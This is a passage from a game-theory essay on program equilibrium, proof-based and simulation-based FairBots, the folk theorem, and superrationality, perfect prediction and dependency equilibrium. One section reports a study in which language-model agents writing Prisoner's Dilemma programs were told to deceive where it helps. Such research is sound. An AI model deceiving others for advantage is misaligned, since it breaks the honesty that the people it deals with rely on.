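In *Decision Theories, Part 3.75*, orthonormal repaired the proof by changing both Masquerade and FairBot. Masquerade now tests only two masks, FairBot and DefectBot (which always defects). It no longer tests "always C", which would never be the best mask against another Masquerade, or "opposite", because orthonormal could think of no realistic opponent against which it would do better than both remaining masks.

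The new FairBot searches for proofs that its opponent cooperates and for proofs that it defects, and copies whichever move it proves first. It searches through a series of increasingly strong proof systems. PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom saying that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds an axiom saying that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. At each level, FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation first, so that two FairBots don't both defect. Because FairBot stops as soon as it proves either move, other programs can predict it without having to show that an entire search found no proof.

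The results now build on one another:

| Result | System in which orthonormal proves it |
|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | PA |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| Masquerade defects against DefectBot | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and FairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
| Two Masquerades cooperate | PA+4 |

In the last case, PA+4 can prove that each Masquerade gets 2 from the FairBot mask and 1 from the DefectBot mask. Each Masquerade then looks for a proof that the other cooperates. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, as it does for two FairBots.

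Readers also found a gap in the proof that Masquerade and FairBot cooperate. Even if PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, FairBot might defect because it has already found a proof in a weaker system that Masquerade defects. A proof in PA+3 can't rule this out by assuming that PA+3 is consistent. One reader showed that this case leads to a contradiction. If FairBot defected for this reason, Masquerade would defect, which it does only if PA+3 doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates. PA+3 would then have to be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. But PA+3 would also prove both that Masquerade cooperates and that it defects, so it would be inconsistent. orthonormal accepted this argument.

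Another reader suggested a much shorter program. It defects if a short search proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if only a longer search proves it, and otherwise defects. It exploits always C, whose cooperation is easy to prove, and cooperates with its own copy, whose cooperation takes longer to prove. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates after a long, pointless calculation, while Masquerade defects against it. Orthonormal complained that the shorter program would have earned 3 instead of 2 against this opponent if its second search had been weaker.

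### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues give a simpler program, PrudentBot, with the same main results. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, passes the first test but fails the second.

The table shows what each program on the left gets against each opponent along the top.

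| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | Its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Masquerade | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot gets the same payoffs as Danielson's constrained maximiser, and PrudentBot gets the same payoffs as his reciprocal cooperator. Danielson had to arrange for his programs to cooperate with their copies, whereas FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with theirs as a consequence of Löb's theorem.

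PrudentBot's second test needs the stronger system because of the problem that made the first Masquerade fail. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, but PA+1 can. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it couldn't confirm that its copy defects against DefectBot, and the two copies would defect against each other.

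Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, whose moves depend only on which statements about their opponent's moves are provable. They prove that such an agent must consider how its opponent treats some third program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Suppose an agent considers only how its opponent treats the agent itself. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent therefore has the same information about FairBot as about CooperateBot, and must treat them alike.

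Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, though it may look more like a virtue. They give the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting their friends. The virus could have mutated into something much worse but didn't, so we could describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates. Nobody thinks the person should repay the virus by spreading it. The example shows that it would be absurd to cooperate with everything that "cooperates". It is less convincing when CooperateBot stands for a trusting person, but if Row cares about that person, the payoffs should already reflect it.

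These results have been checked more than most in this area. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that calculates how modal agents play against each other. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns (2026) has also formalised these agents in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

### What the program responds to

Column has Row's code but doesn't know what Row will do, so it can't follow the rule "see what Row does, then do the same" or the rule "do what I think Row will do". Vladimir Nesov, who discussed the algorithm with orthonormal and other readers, pointed out that it is therefore wrong to say Masquerade sees what the opponent does and matches it.

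Nesov describes this kind of program as looking for a link between the two moves. In a simple version, Row searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, Column cooperates, and if I defect, Column defects". If Row finds a proof, it cooperates. Row learns less from this statement than it would from a forecast, since the statement leaves open which move Column will make. But it is enough to show that cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

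This avoids Taylor's objection to metagames, because neither move is a response to the other. Each move follows from the two programs' code, and the link between the moves is a theorem. This link is a logical dependence. An FDT agent's graph already contains it as an arrow from the agent's procedure to Column's move, but Row has to prove that the link exists.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program's benefit from cooperating comes when its opponent reads its code and predicts that it will cooperate, before the program produces its output. A program that chose its output by CDT would still defect.

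The programmer's choice of program does causally affect how opponents play, so even a programmer who follows CDT could have reason to submit FairBot. One reader therefore objected that the real players are the programmers, that submitting code is a binding commitment, and that game theorists have long known that binding commitments resolve most dilemmas. This describes the tournament fairly, but the programmers need not have negotiated, or even known about each other, because the programs can identify the deal themselves.

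### What the method requires

The program must be able to read its opponent's code, and that code must be what actually runs. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. They see only the slightest resemblance between their programs and people reading each other's intentions. Governments and companies may be closer, but Barasz and colleagues don't think the results apply straightforwardly even there.

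Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when the code is only partly readable. Their version of FairBot receives a list of possible opponent programs and their probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is high enough. It can still get 0, because the real opponent may not be one of the programs it counted. Partial information is useless if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other but behaves differently. For example, if Row can only try out Column's program on a few test cases, Column can submit one that cooperates in those cases and defects in the real game, which returns the players to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

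The programs also need enough time to find their proofs. A FairBot that can actually run has to stop searching at some proof length, and two FairBots that stop too early will both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* gives a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which shows that they cooperate once the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have checked this result in Lean. But the searches may be impractically long, especially for Masquerade. Proving that a search found nothing can take a proof exponentially longer than the search, and each step from PA to PA+4 represents such an increase.

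However long a program searches, some opponents will take too long to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of FairBots that wait longer and longer before cooperating. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with those that wait long enough. Another opponent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. For any two modal agents that don't always behave alike, there is another that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so no program can do best against every opponent. In games with several good deals, two programs of the Masquerade type may also each require a different one.

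Finally, someone has to divide the world into players before the program starts, because Masquerade receives its own code, its opponent's code and the payoff table as separate inputs. A reader of the original post objected that the world doesn't come divided into the agent, other agents and everything else, and that the program can't find these divisions itself. With the cold virus, for example, someone has to decide whether the virus is a player before a program can test how it would respond. UDT doesn't need these divisions, because it treats the whole world as a list of programs.

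## Nash equilibrium among programs

Orthonormal looked for one program that would do well against any opponent. But for a contestant who expects the others to choose their programs carefully, the best program depends on what they submit. The contestants are then playing an ordinary game with programs in place of actions, and game theorists call its Nash equilibria program equilibria. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defined the term, building on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

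A program in this game is a policy whose observation is the opponent's code. The rules have to cover programs that never stop running. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes either that every program is sure to stop or that one that doesn't stop plays some default move, such as D. He also lets each program read its own code, though a programmer could instead write a program that reproduces its own text.

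### Three programs

Suppose each player can submit CooperateBot, DefectBot or CliqueBot. CliqueBot, Tennenholtz's example, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column: CooperateBot | Column: DefectBot | Column: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row: DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
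| Row: CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells without CliqueBot are the original payoff table. CooperateBot can't be part of an equilibrium, because a player always gets 1 more by switching from it to DefectBot. DefectBot against CliqueBot isn't an equilibrium either, because both players get 1 and the player with DefectBot could get 2 by switching to CliqueBot.

That leaves two pairs, and both are equilibria. If both players submit DefectBot, a player who switches to CliqueBot still gets 1, and one who switches to CooperateBot gets 0. If both submit CliqueBot, a player who switches to DefectBot drops from 2 to 1, and one who switches to CooperateBot drops to 0. Letting players choose programs at random adds no equilibria, because CliqueBot does better than DefectBot whenever there is any chance of meeting another CliqueBot.

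The cooperative pair is still an equilibrium if the players can submit any program. Column's CliqueBot defects against any program whose code differs from its own, so Row gets at most 1 by switching.

### Why defecting stops paying

If the players choose actions, Row can switch to D while Column's move stays at C, and Row gains 1. When they choose programs instead, Column's code stays fixed but can output a different move if Row's code changes. Row would get 3 by defecting against a cooperating CliqueBot, but no program Row could submit leads to that outcome.

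Row's choice affects Column's move by ordinary causation, so the players don't need FDT, or any view about logical dependence, to see that defecting would leave them worse off.

Both players can also respond to each other here without the circularity of response rules, because CliqueBot's output depends on the other program's text, which exists before either program runs.

Defecting stops benefiting Row only if Column's program can detect the change in Row's program. Duclaux and colleagues showed that it may not be able to with partial information. It can if it reads the full code, because a program that behaves differently must have different code.

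### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz also proved a general result about which payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium. Game theorists call it a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state that payoffs can occur in equilibrium if and only if they meet two conditions:

- They are feasible, meaning that the players can get them on average by each choosing an action or randomising independently.
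- They are individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The proof for two players uses a more general CliqueBot:

1. Pick the strategies that produce the desired payoffs, such as "Row cooperates with probability *x* and Column with probability *y*".
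2. Write one text with instructions for both roles. It tells each program to play its part if the opponent has submitted the same text, and otherwise to hold the opponent to the minimax payoff.
3. If both players submit this text, they get the desired payoffs. A player who submits anything else gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no improvement.
4. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who was getting less than 1 could switch to DefectBot and get at least 1.

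In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row cooperates a fraction *x* of the time and Column a fraction *y*, Row averages 2*y* + 1 − *x* and Column averages 2*x* + 1 − *y*. The equilibrium outcomes are those where both averages are at least 1, which happens exactly when neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. At one extreme, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, which gives Row 1 and Column 2.5.

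Tennenholtz allowed only "loop-free" programs, which always stop. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2009) allows general programs but reduces a player's payoff according to the computing time used. It proves a more general folk theorem for that setting.

### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

The theorem also covers mutual defection, because when *x* and *y* are both 0, neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Duclaux and colleagues show that in any game, if a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, two programs that always play those actions are a program equilibrium, because neither program reacts when the other changes. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but doesn't give the players a reason to expect it.

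In the three-program table, Row has a good reason to submit CliqueBot anyway, because it never does worse than DefectBot and does better against another CliqueBot. This no longer holds once the players have more programs to choose from. If Column submits a program that cooperates only with DefectBot's exact code, DefectBot gets 3 against it and CliqueBot gets 1. Nobody has an obvious reason to submit such a program, but Row can't rule it out from the payoffs alone.

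Evolution might favour the cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations containing eight programs, including a FairBot with a limit on proof length. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Programs met at random, and those that scored above average became more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation.

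These populations started with some of every program, so conditional cooperators could meet from the start. The process only changes the shares of programs already present, so a population of only DefectBots would never change. The simulations are therefore better evidence for cooperation among varied programs than for how it could begin among defectors.

### CliqueBot is fragile

CliqueBot has the same weakness as J. V. Howard's program, which cooperates only with exact copies. Cooper and colleagues point out that if another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other. With *k* equally common versions, a CliqueBot meets its own version in one of every *k* games on average, so its average payoff is 1 + 1/*k*. With ten versions, that is 1.1, barely more than DefectBot gets.

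To do better, the programmers have to agree on an exact program text before submitting. The programs in the folk theorem's proof have the same problem, because they punish any difference in code, even one that doesn't affect how a program plays.

The proof-based FairBot avoids this by looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates. But proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper and colleagues note, while running the network is much easier.

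### A FairBot that simulates its opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program called ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

If the programs never cooperated outright, two copies would simulate each other forever. But each program in the chain of simulations cooperates outright with probability ε, which ends the chain. The chain reaches *n* simulations with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is 9, and the chance of 50 or more is about half a percent.

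The last program in the chain cooperates outright. The program that simulated it copies this move, and each earlier program does the same, back to the real game. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate, and each player gets 2.

Suppose Column submits DefectBot instead. Row's program cooperates with probability ε, giving Column 3, and otherwise sees the defection and copies it, giving Column 1. Column's average is

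3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

which is less than 2 when ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.1, Column gets 1.2.

Column could also submit a program that cooperates with probability *x*. The program can't tell the simulation from the real game, so this probability is the same in both. Row's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*, and Column's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*x*. When ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with *x* and reaches its maximum of 2 when Column's program always cooperates, so two ε-grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium.

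Two ε-grounded FairBots also cooperate if they have different values of ε or are written in different languages, since neither compares program texts. But unlike the proof-based FairBot, an ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector. It averages 1 − ε against DefectBot, slightly less than DefectBot would get in its place.

This makes mutual defection a little harder to leave. In the three-program table, a player could switch from DefectBot to CliqueBot without lowering their payoff, but switching to an ε-grounded FairBot lowers it by ε if the opponent keeps defecting. Suppose Column submits an ε-grounded FairBot with probability *p* and otherwise DefectBot. Row does better with an ε-grounded FairBot than with DefectBot when *p* exceeds ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 at ε = 0.1. A smaller ε lowers this threshold but makes the simulations run longer.

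### Three or more players

Simulation gets harder with more players. If three programs each simulate both of the others, every simulation can start two more, and Cooper and colleagues show that the process may never end. At ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, and the chance that they all finish is at most one in nine.

Each program could instead simulate one other player chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2, if ε is at most 1/3. Defecting in this game punishes everybody, so a program doesn't need to identify who defected first.

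It fails if a punishment has to target the right player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, Player 1 can punish Player 2 or Player 3 by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If Player 1's program simulates Player 2 and the result is a defection, Player 2 may only be punishing Player 3, so Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by fixing in advance how deep each program's simulations go. The program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is zero, it moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, after removing numbers from the front of the sequence, so every simulation starts with a lower count and the simulations must end when the count reaches zero. The simulated moves form a history like that of a repeated game, so a program can check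 which one defected first.

If all the programs read the same random sequence, this method gives a folk theorem for any number of players, meaning that any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff can occur in equilibrium. These include payoffs that require the players to randomise together, as when two players toss a coin to decide which of them defects. For small ε the average running time is infinite, but finite if the programs store and reuse the results of repeated simulations.

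If each program has its own random sequence, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two pirates do, the lawyer enforces a split that gives everyone 9.

Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs independently detect this in simulation, each at most three quarters of the time. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so in at most 9/16 of games, and the defector averages at least 10.75 gold pieces. If they respond by defecting, the defector still averages more than 10.6. Both averages are higher than the 10 it would get by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

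A more elaborate simulation wouldn't help. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs can achieve full cooperation among the pirates if they use the others' code only by running it, have no shared source of randomness, and can't punish one another by running forever. Programs that compare texts can achieve it, so simulation can't replace text comparison in every game.

The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem. Each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two moves, and for games of this kind Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem covers every feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets more than 1.

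### Programs written by language models

A language model can read a program without running it or proving anything about it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues used this ability to train agents that adapt to each other's code. Agents that learn to play games usually store their policies as neural networks, but one network can't easily interpret another's millions of parameters, so Lin and colleagues write the policies as source code instead.

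Two agents take turns. On each turn, one agent's language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the other agent's code and writes a program to play against it. The system runs the program and converts any error messages and the resulting payoffs into written feedback, which it uses to revise the model's instructions. After a fixed number of turns, the system returns the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

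Lin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | What the agents must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | Match on the best of three actions, worth 3 each | Best combined payoff, 6, immediately |
| Climbing game | Match on an action worth 11 each, where some mismatches cost each player 30 | Best combined payoff, 22, immediately |
| Penalty game | Reach an outcome worth 10 each and avoid the penalised ones | Best outcome within one update |
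| Foraging on a 5 × 5 grid | Collect food that takes both agents to load | Some episodes near the best observed score, about 0.554, but an unstable average |

None of these is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first three, both players always get the same payoff, so neither can gain by exploiting the other, and the best outcome is already a Nash equilibrium among actions. The two programs that Lin and colleagues print for the climbing game always play the first action and never read the opponent's code. The language model read that code while writing each program, but the programs themselves can't react if the opponent changes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program like this is to defect.

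*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) comes closer to testing program equilibrium. Its agents use the language model Kimi K2 to write programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated over ten rounds, and each program receives the other's code. The agents rewrite their programs nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. Some agents have instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helps.

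The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first version and much less after that. They settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, which one-shot games lack. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to model evolution, populations of non-deceptive agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

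They also tested how well language models understand such programs. The models read the code of 239 strategies and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, which is above the 75% accuracy at which matching a predicted move gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. But predicting how a program treats a fixed opponent is easier than predicting how it will treat the program reading it, whose own move depends on its prediction.

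### Choosing a program and choosing a move

A player who follows CDT can have good reason to submit CliqueBot, as with FairBot. Suppose Row thinks that Column will submit CliqueBot with probability *p* and DefectBot otherwise. Submitting CliqueBot is then worth 1 + *p* to Row, and submitting DefectBot is worth 1. CDT therefore recommends CliqueBot whenever *p* is above zero.

If Row can change the move after Column's program has read Row's text, Row will defect, because nothing Row does at that point can affect Column's move. If Column expects this, Row's text gives Column no information about Row's move, and Column has no reason to submit CliqueBot. Program equilibrium therefore requires that players be unable to override the moves their submitted code chooses.

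A submitted program that chooses its action by CDT when it runs will defect. For cooperation, the programmer has to submit a program that cooperates even though defecting is the better action at that point by CDT's standards.

A CDT program playing against an ε-grounded FairBot may, however, be unable to tell whether it is in the real game or a simulation. Suppose that in either case it maximizes Row's payoff in the real game. Cooperating lowers that payoff by 1 if this is the real game, but raises it by 2 if this is the simulation, because the FairBot will copy the move. There are on average 1 − ε simulated runs for every real one. If the program weights the two possibilities accordingly, it cooperates when 2(1 − ε) > 1, which again means ε < 1/2. If it can tell that it is in the real game, it defects.

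## Picking the joint outcome by stability or mutual prediction

Suppose the players can't submit programs or read each other's code. Row can still pick a cell of the payoff table and play Row's part in it, but needs a rule for picking the cell. The usual rule in game theory is stability: pick a cell where neither player would gain by changing only their own action.

In this table that cell is (D, D), the only Nash equilibrium. So if Row picks a joint outcome by this rule, Row plays D, just like a player who compares C with D directly.

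### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed correlated equilibrium, which drops this requirement. As *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) describes it, the players agree on a probability for each cell of the payoff table. A chance device then draws a cell, and each player learns only their own action in it. The agreement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can do better by disobeying while the other obeys.

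This can help in other games, such as the game of Hawk and Dove that Spohn takes from Aumann. Each player can yield or hold out. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both hold out, each gets 0. Suppose the device tells both to yield half the time, only Row to yield a quarter of the time, and only Column to yield a quarter of the time. If Row hears "yield", the chance that Column heard the same is 2/3, so yielding and holding out both have an expected payoff of 14/3 and Row has no reason to disobey. If Row hears "hold out", Row knows that Column will yield, so obeying gives Row 7 and disobeying gives 6. Each player averages 5.25, compared with about 4.67 in the only Nash equilibrium that treats them equally.

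The device can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose it always picks (C, C), and Row expects Column to obey. Row then gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A player told to cooperate by any other device would also gain by disobeying, because defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other player does. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (D, D) with certainty.

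The device links the players' moves, but when Row thinks about disobeying, Row still holds Column's move fixed. Bonanno states this assumption as a condition on beliefs. Whichever move Row supposes making, Row must consider the same moves by Column possible. If Row also gives those moves the same probabilities under each supposition, Row defects, as under CDT. To pick (C, C) for the sake of their own payoffs, the players must believe, and need a reason to believe, that a change in one player's move would go with a change in the other's.

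### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter set out his idea of superrational players in a *Scientific American* column in 1983. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, quotes the column and turns its argument into a formal rule:

1. Assume that the game has one rational choice, which reasoning alone can find.
2. In a symmetric game, both players have the same actions and face the same payoffs, so the rational choice is the same for both. The outcome must be on the diagonal of the table, where the players' moves match.
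3. Pick the diagonal cell with the highest payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcomes where both players choose the same action are (C, C), worth 2 to each player, and (D, D), worth 1 to each, so superrational players cooperate. The argument covers more players than the twin case does, because the players don't have to share a program or a history. Hofstadter compares the problem to arithmetic, where everyone who reasons correctly gets the same answer.

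The players must both be ideal reasoners, know this about each other, and accept that the problem has a single answer. Spohn doubts that even this is enough. He discusses a similar argument, the "mirror principle", which holds that two people in the same decision situation act the same way. He accepts the conclusion that they should cooperate but thinks the argument is too quick. Two players who both defect because D dominates C also reason alike, so mutual defection fits the principle just as well as mutual cooperation. Row can infer from the game's symmetry that the moves will match, but that doesn't justify choosing as though Row's own reasoning could settle which matching pair occurs.

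A critic can also object that Row still has a reason to defect after concluding that cooperating is rational. Suppose Row is confident that Column has reached the same conclusion. Column won't see Row's move, so Row could defect and get 3. The superrational reply is that if this is a good reason to defect, Column will have it too, and both will get 1. That reply requires the players' reasoning to match all the way to the final move. If Column stops at "cooperate" but Row reasons one step further and defects, Row gets 3 and Column gets 0.

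The rule also depends on exact symmetry. If mutual cooperation paid Row 2.5 instead of 2, the players would face much the same problem, but Hofstadter's argument would no longer strictly apply. Some symmetric games have no good outcome on the diagonal. In Wei Dai's game, where the copies need to give different answers, both diagonal cells pay nothing. They also tie, and Fourny is unsure what Hofstadter would want players to do in a tie.

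### Perfect prediction

Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, wanted to extend superrational reasoning to games that aren't symmetric. He built on work by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. With colleagues, Fourny had already defined a "perfect prediction equilibrium" for games in which the players move in turn. He calls the version for payoff tables the perfectly transparent equilibrium. It rests on two assumptions:

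- **Knowledge:** The players know what the outcome will be, and if any of them had chosen differently, they would have known that outcome instead.
- **Rationality:** All the players are rational, and if any of them had chosen differently, they would all still have been rational.

To find the equilibrium, Fourny works out the highest payoff that each player can guarantee and removes every cell that gives a player less than that. He then recalculates the guarantees from the remaining cells and repeats the process until he can't remove any more. The guarantees in the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same for both players:

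| Round | Cells at the start | C guarantees | D guarantees | Cells Fourny removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC, CD, DC, DD | 0 | 1 | CD, DC |
| 2 | CC, DD | 2 | 1 | DD |

Only CC remains. Round 1 requires no unusual reasoning. If Row knew that the outcome would be CD, cooperating would be irrational, because Row would get 0 when defecting would guarantee at least 1. The same argument applies to Column in DC.

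The argument departs from ordinary game theory in round 2. Suppose the outcome is DD and Row knows it. Row asks what would have happened if Row had cooperated. By assumption, Row would still have been rational and would have known the outcome. The outcome couldn't have been CD, because Row would have knowingly accepted 0. It must have been CC, which is worth 2 to Row. It is therefore irrational for Row to defect and get 1.

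Fourny also has to show that cooperating is rational, which doesn't follow from the irrationality of defecting. Suppose the outcome is CC and Row asks what would have happened if Row had defected. Column would still have been rational and would have known the outcome, so Column would have defected too rather than get 0. The outcome would have been DD, and Row would have got 1 instead of 2.

The weak point is Row's inference in round 2. Row concludes that Column would have cooperated because otherwise Row's own cooperation would have been foolish. Someone who holds Column's move fixed at D would conclude instead that cooperating would have been foolish. Row's conclusion follows only because Fourny assumes that Row would have been rational whatever Row did, and this assumption supplies the link between the players' moves that the argument needs.

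Fourny contrasts his approach with both CDT and EDT. As in CDT, the player considers what would have happened if they had chosen differently, but the other player's prediction can vary with the choice, even though the choice didn't cause it. This approach is close to FDT, but a follower of FDT looks for the link between choice and prediction in a shared procedure or in a prediction of that procedure. Fourny instead assumes that the predictions would have been right.

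His method does work without symmetry. In one of his examples, each player has three actions:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Row plays E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Row plays F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row's best reply to each of Column's actions is F, and Column's best reply to F is C, so the only Nash equilibrium gives Row 5 and Column 6. In Fourny's first round, Row can guarantee 5 and Column can guarantee 3. This leaves the cells (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Row's action D and Column's action A now each lead only to (6, 8), so Row can guarantee 6 and Column can guarantee 8. Only (6, 8) meets both guarantees, and both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium.

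In some other games, such as Chicken, Fourny's method removes every cell. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Each gets 0 if both go straight and 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, so round 1 removes the crash. Going straight now leads only to the outcome in which the other driver swerves, so each driver can guarantee 3. No cell gives both of them 3, so round 2 removes the three remaining cells and the game has no equilibrium of this kind. Hofstadter's rule still gives an answer, that both should swerve.

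The Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, has no such equilibrium either. In a sample of 12 million games with three actions per player, about 9 million had one. Fourny proves that a game has at most one, and that no other outcome is better for both players. These results cover games in which players don't randomise and never rank two outcomes as equal.

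Under Fourny's assumptions, if either player had deviated, the other would have foreseen it. An objector will therefore say that real players don't meet the assumptions. A good judge of character might correctly predict that Row will cooperate, even though they wouldn't have foreseen it if Row had decided to defect. Fourny's second assumption requires the judge to be right in that case too.

Fourny replies that the players only have to believe that they meet the assumptions. Someone who thinks others can read their intentions is less likely to betray anyone, whether or not the belief is true. This may well describe some honest people. But if Row's belief is false and Column knows it, Column can take 3 and leave Row with 0. Fourny also suggests that players who don't share the belief could leave the original game and sign a binding contract for the outcome his method selects.

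### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn uses probabilities instead of perfect prediction. He first thought of his equilibrium 24 years before the 2007 paper, but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He returned to it because he was so disturbed by what standard theory implies about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under ideal conditions, fully rational players who know how many rounds they will play defect in every one. Spohn thinks this amounts to a refutation of the underlying theory of rationality, and he came to believe that the one-shot game was the place to fix it.

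He starts with a joint probability distribution *p* over the cells. From *p*, Row can calculate how likely Column is to cooperate if Row cooperates, and if Row defects. Row uses these conditional probabilities to calculate each action's expected utility, as in EDT. Roughly, *p* is a dependency equilibrium if every action a player might take under *p* has at least as much expected utility for that player as any alternative.

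This rough definition fails for an outcome such as "both cooperate with certainty". Row never defects under that distribution, so Column's probability of cooperating if Row defects is zero divided by zero. Spohn gets around this by approaching *p* through distributions in which nothing has probability zero. His full definition is that *p* is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, … such that:

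- every cell has a positive probability in every *p*<sub>*r*</sub>,
- the sequence approaches *p* as *r* grows, and
- for each player, each action *a* with positive probability in *p*, and each alternative *b*,

lim E<sub>*r*</sub>(payoff | *a*) ≥ lim E<sub>*r*</sub>(payoff | *b*).

Here E<sub>*r*</sub>(payoff | *a*) is the player's expected payoff under *p*<sub>*r*</sub>, given that the player takes action *a*.

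To check (C, C), take a small number ε and give the cells these probabilities:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| Row plays D | ε² | ε |

They add up to 1, and as ε shrinks to zero they approach certain mutual cooperation. Row's expected payoffs are:

- given C: 2(1 − ε − 2ε²) / (1 − ε − ε²), which approaches 2
- given D: (3ε² + ε) / (ε + ε²) = (1 + 3ε) / (1 + ε), which approaches 1

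At ε = 0.01, C is worth about 1.9998 and D about 1.02. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column, and (C, C) is a dependency equilibrium.

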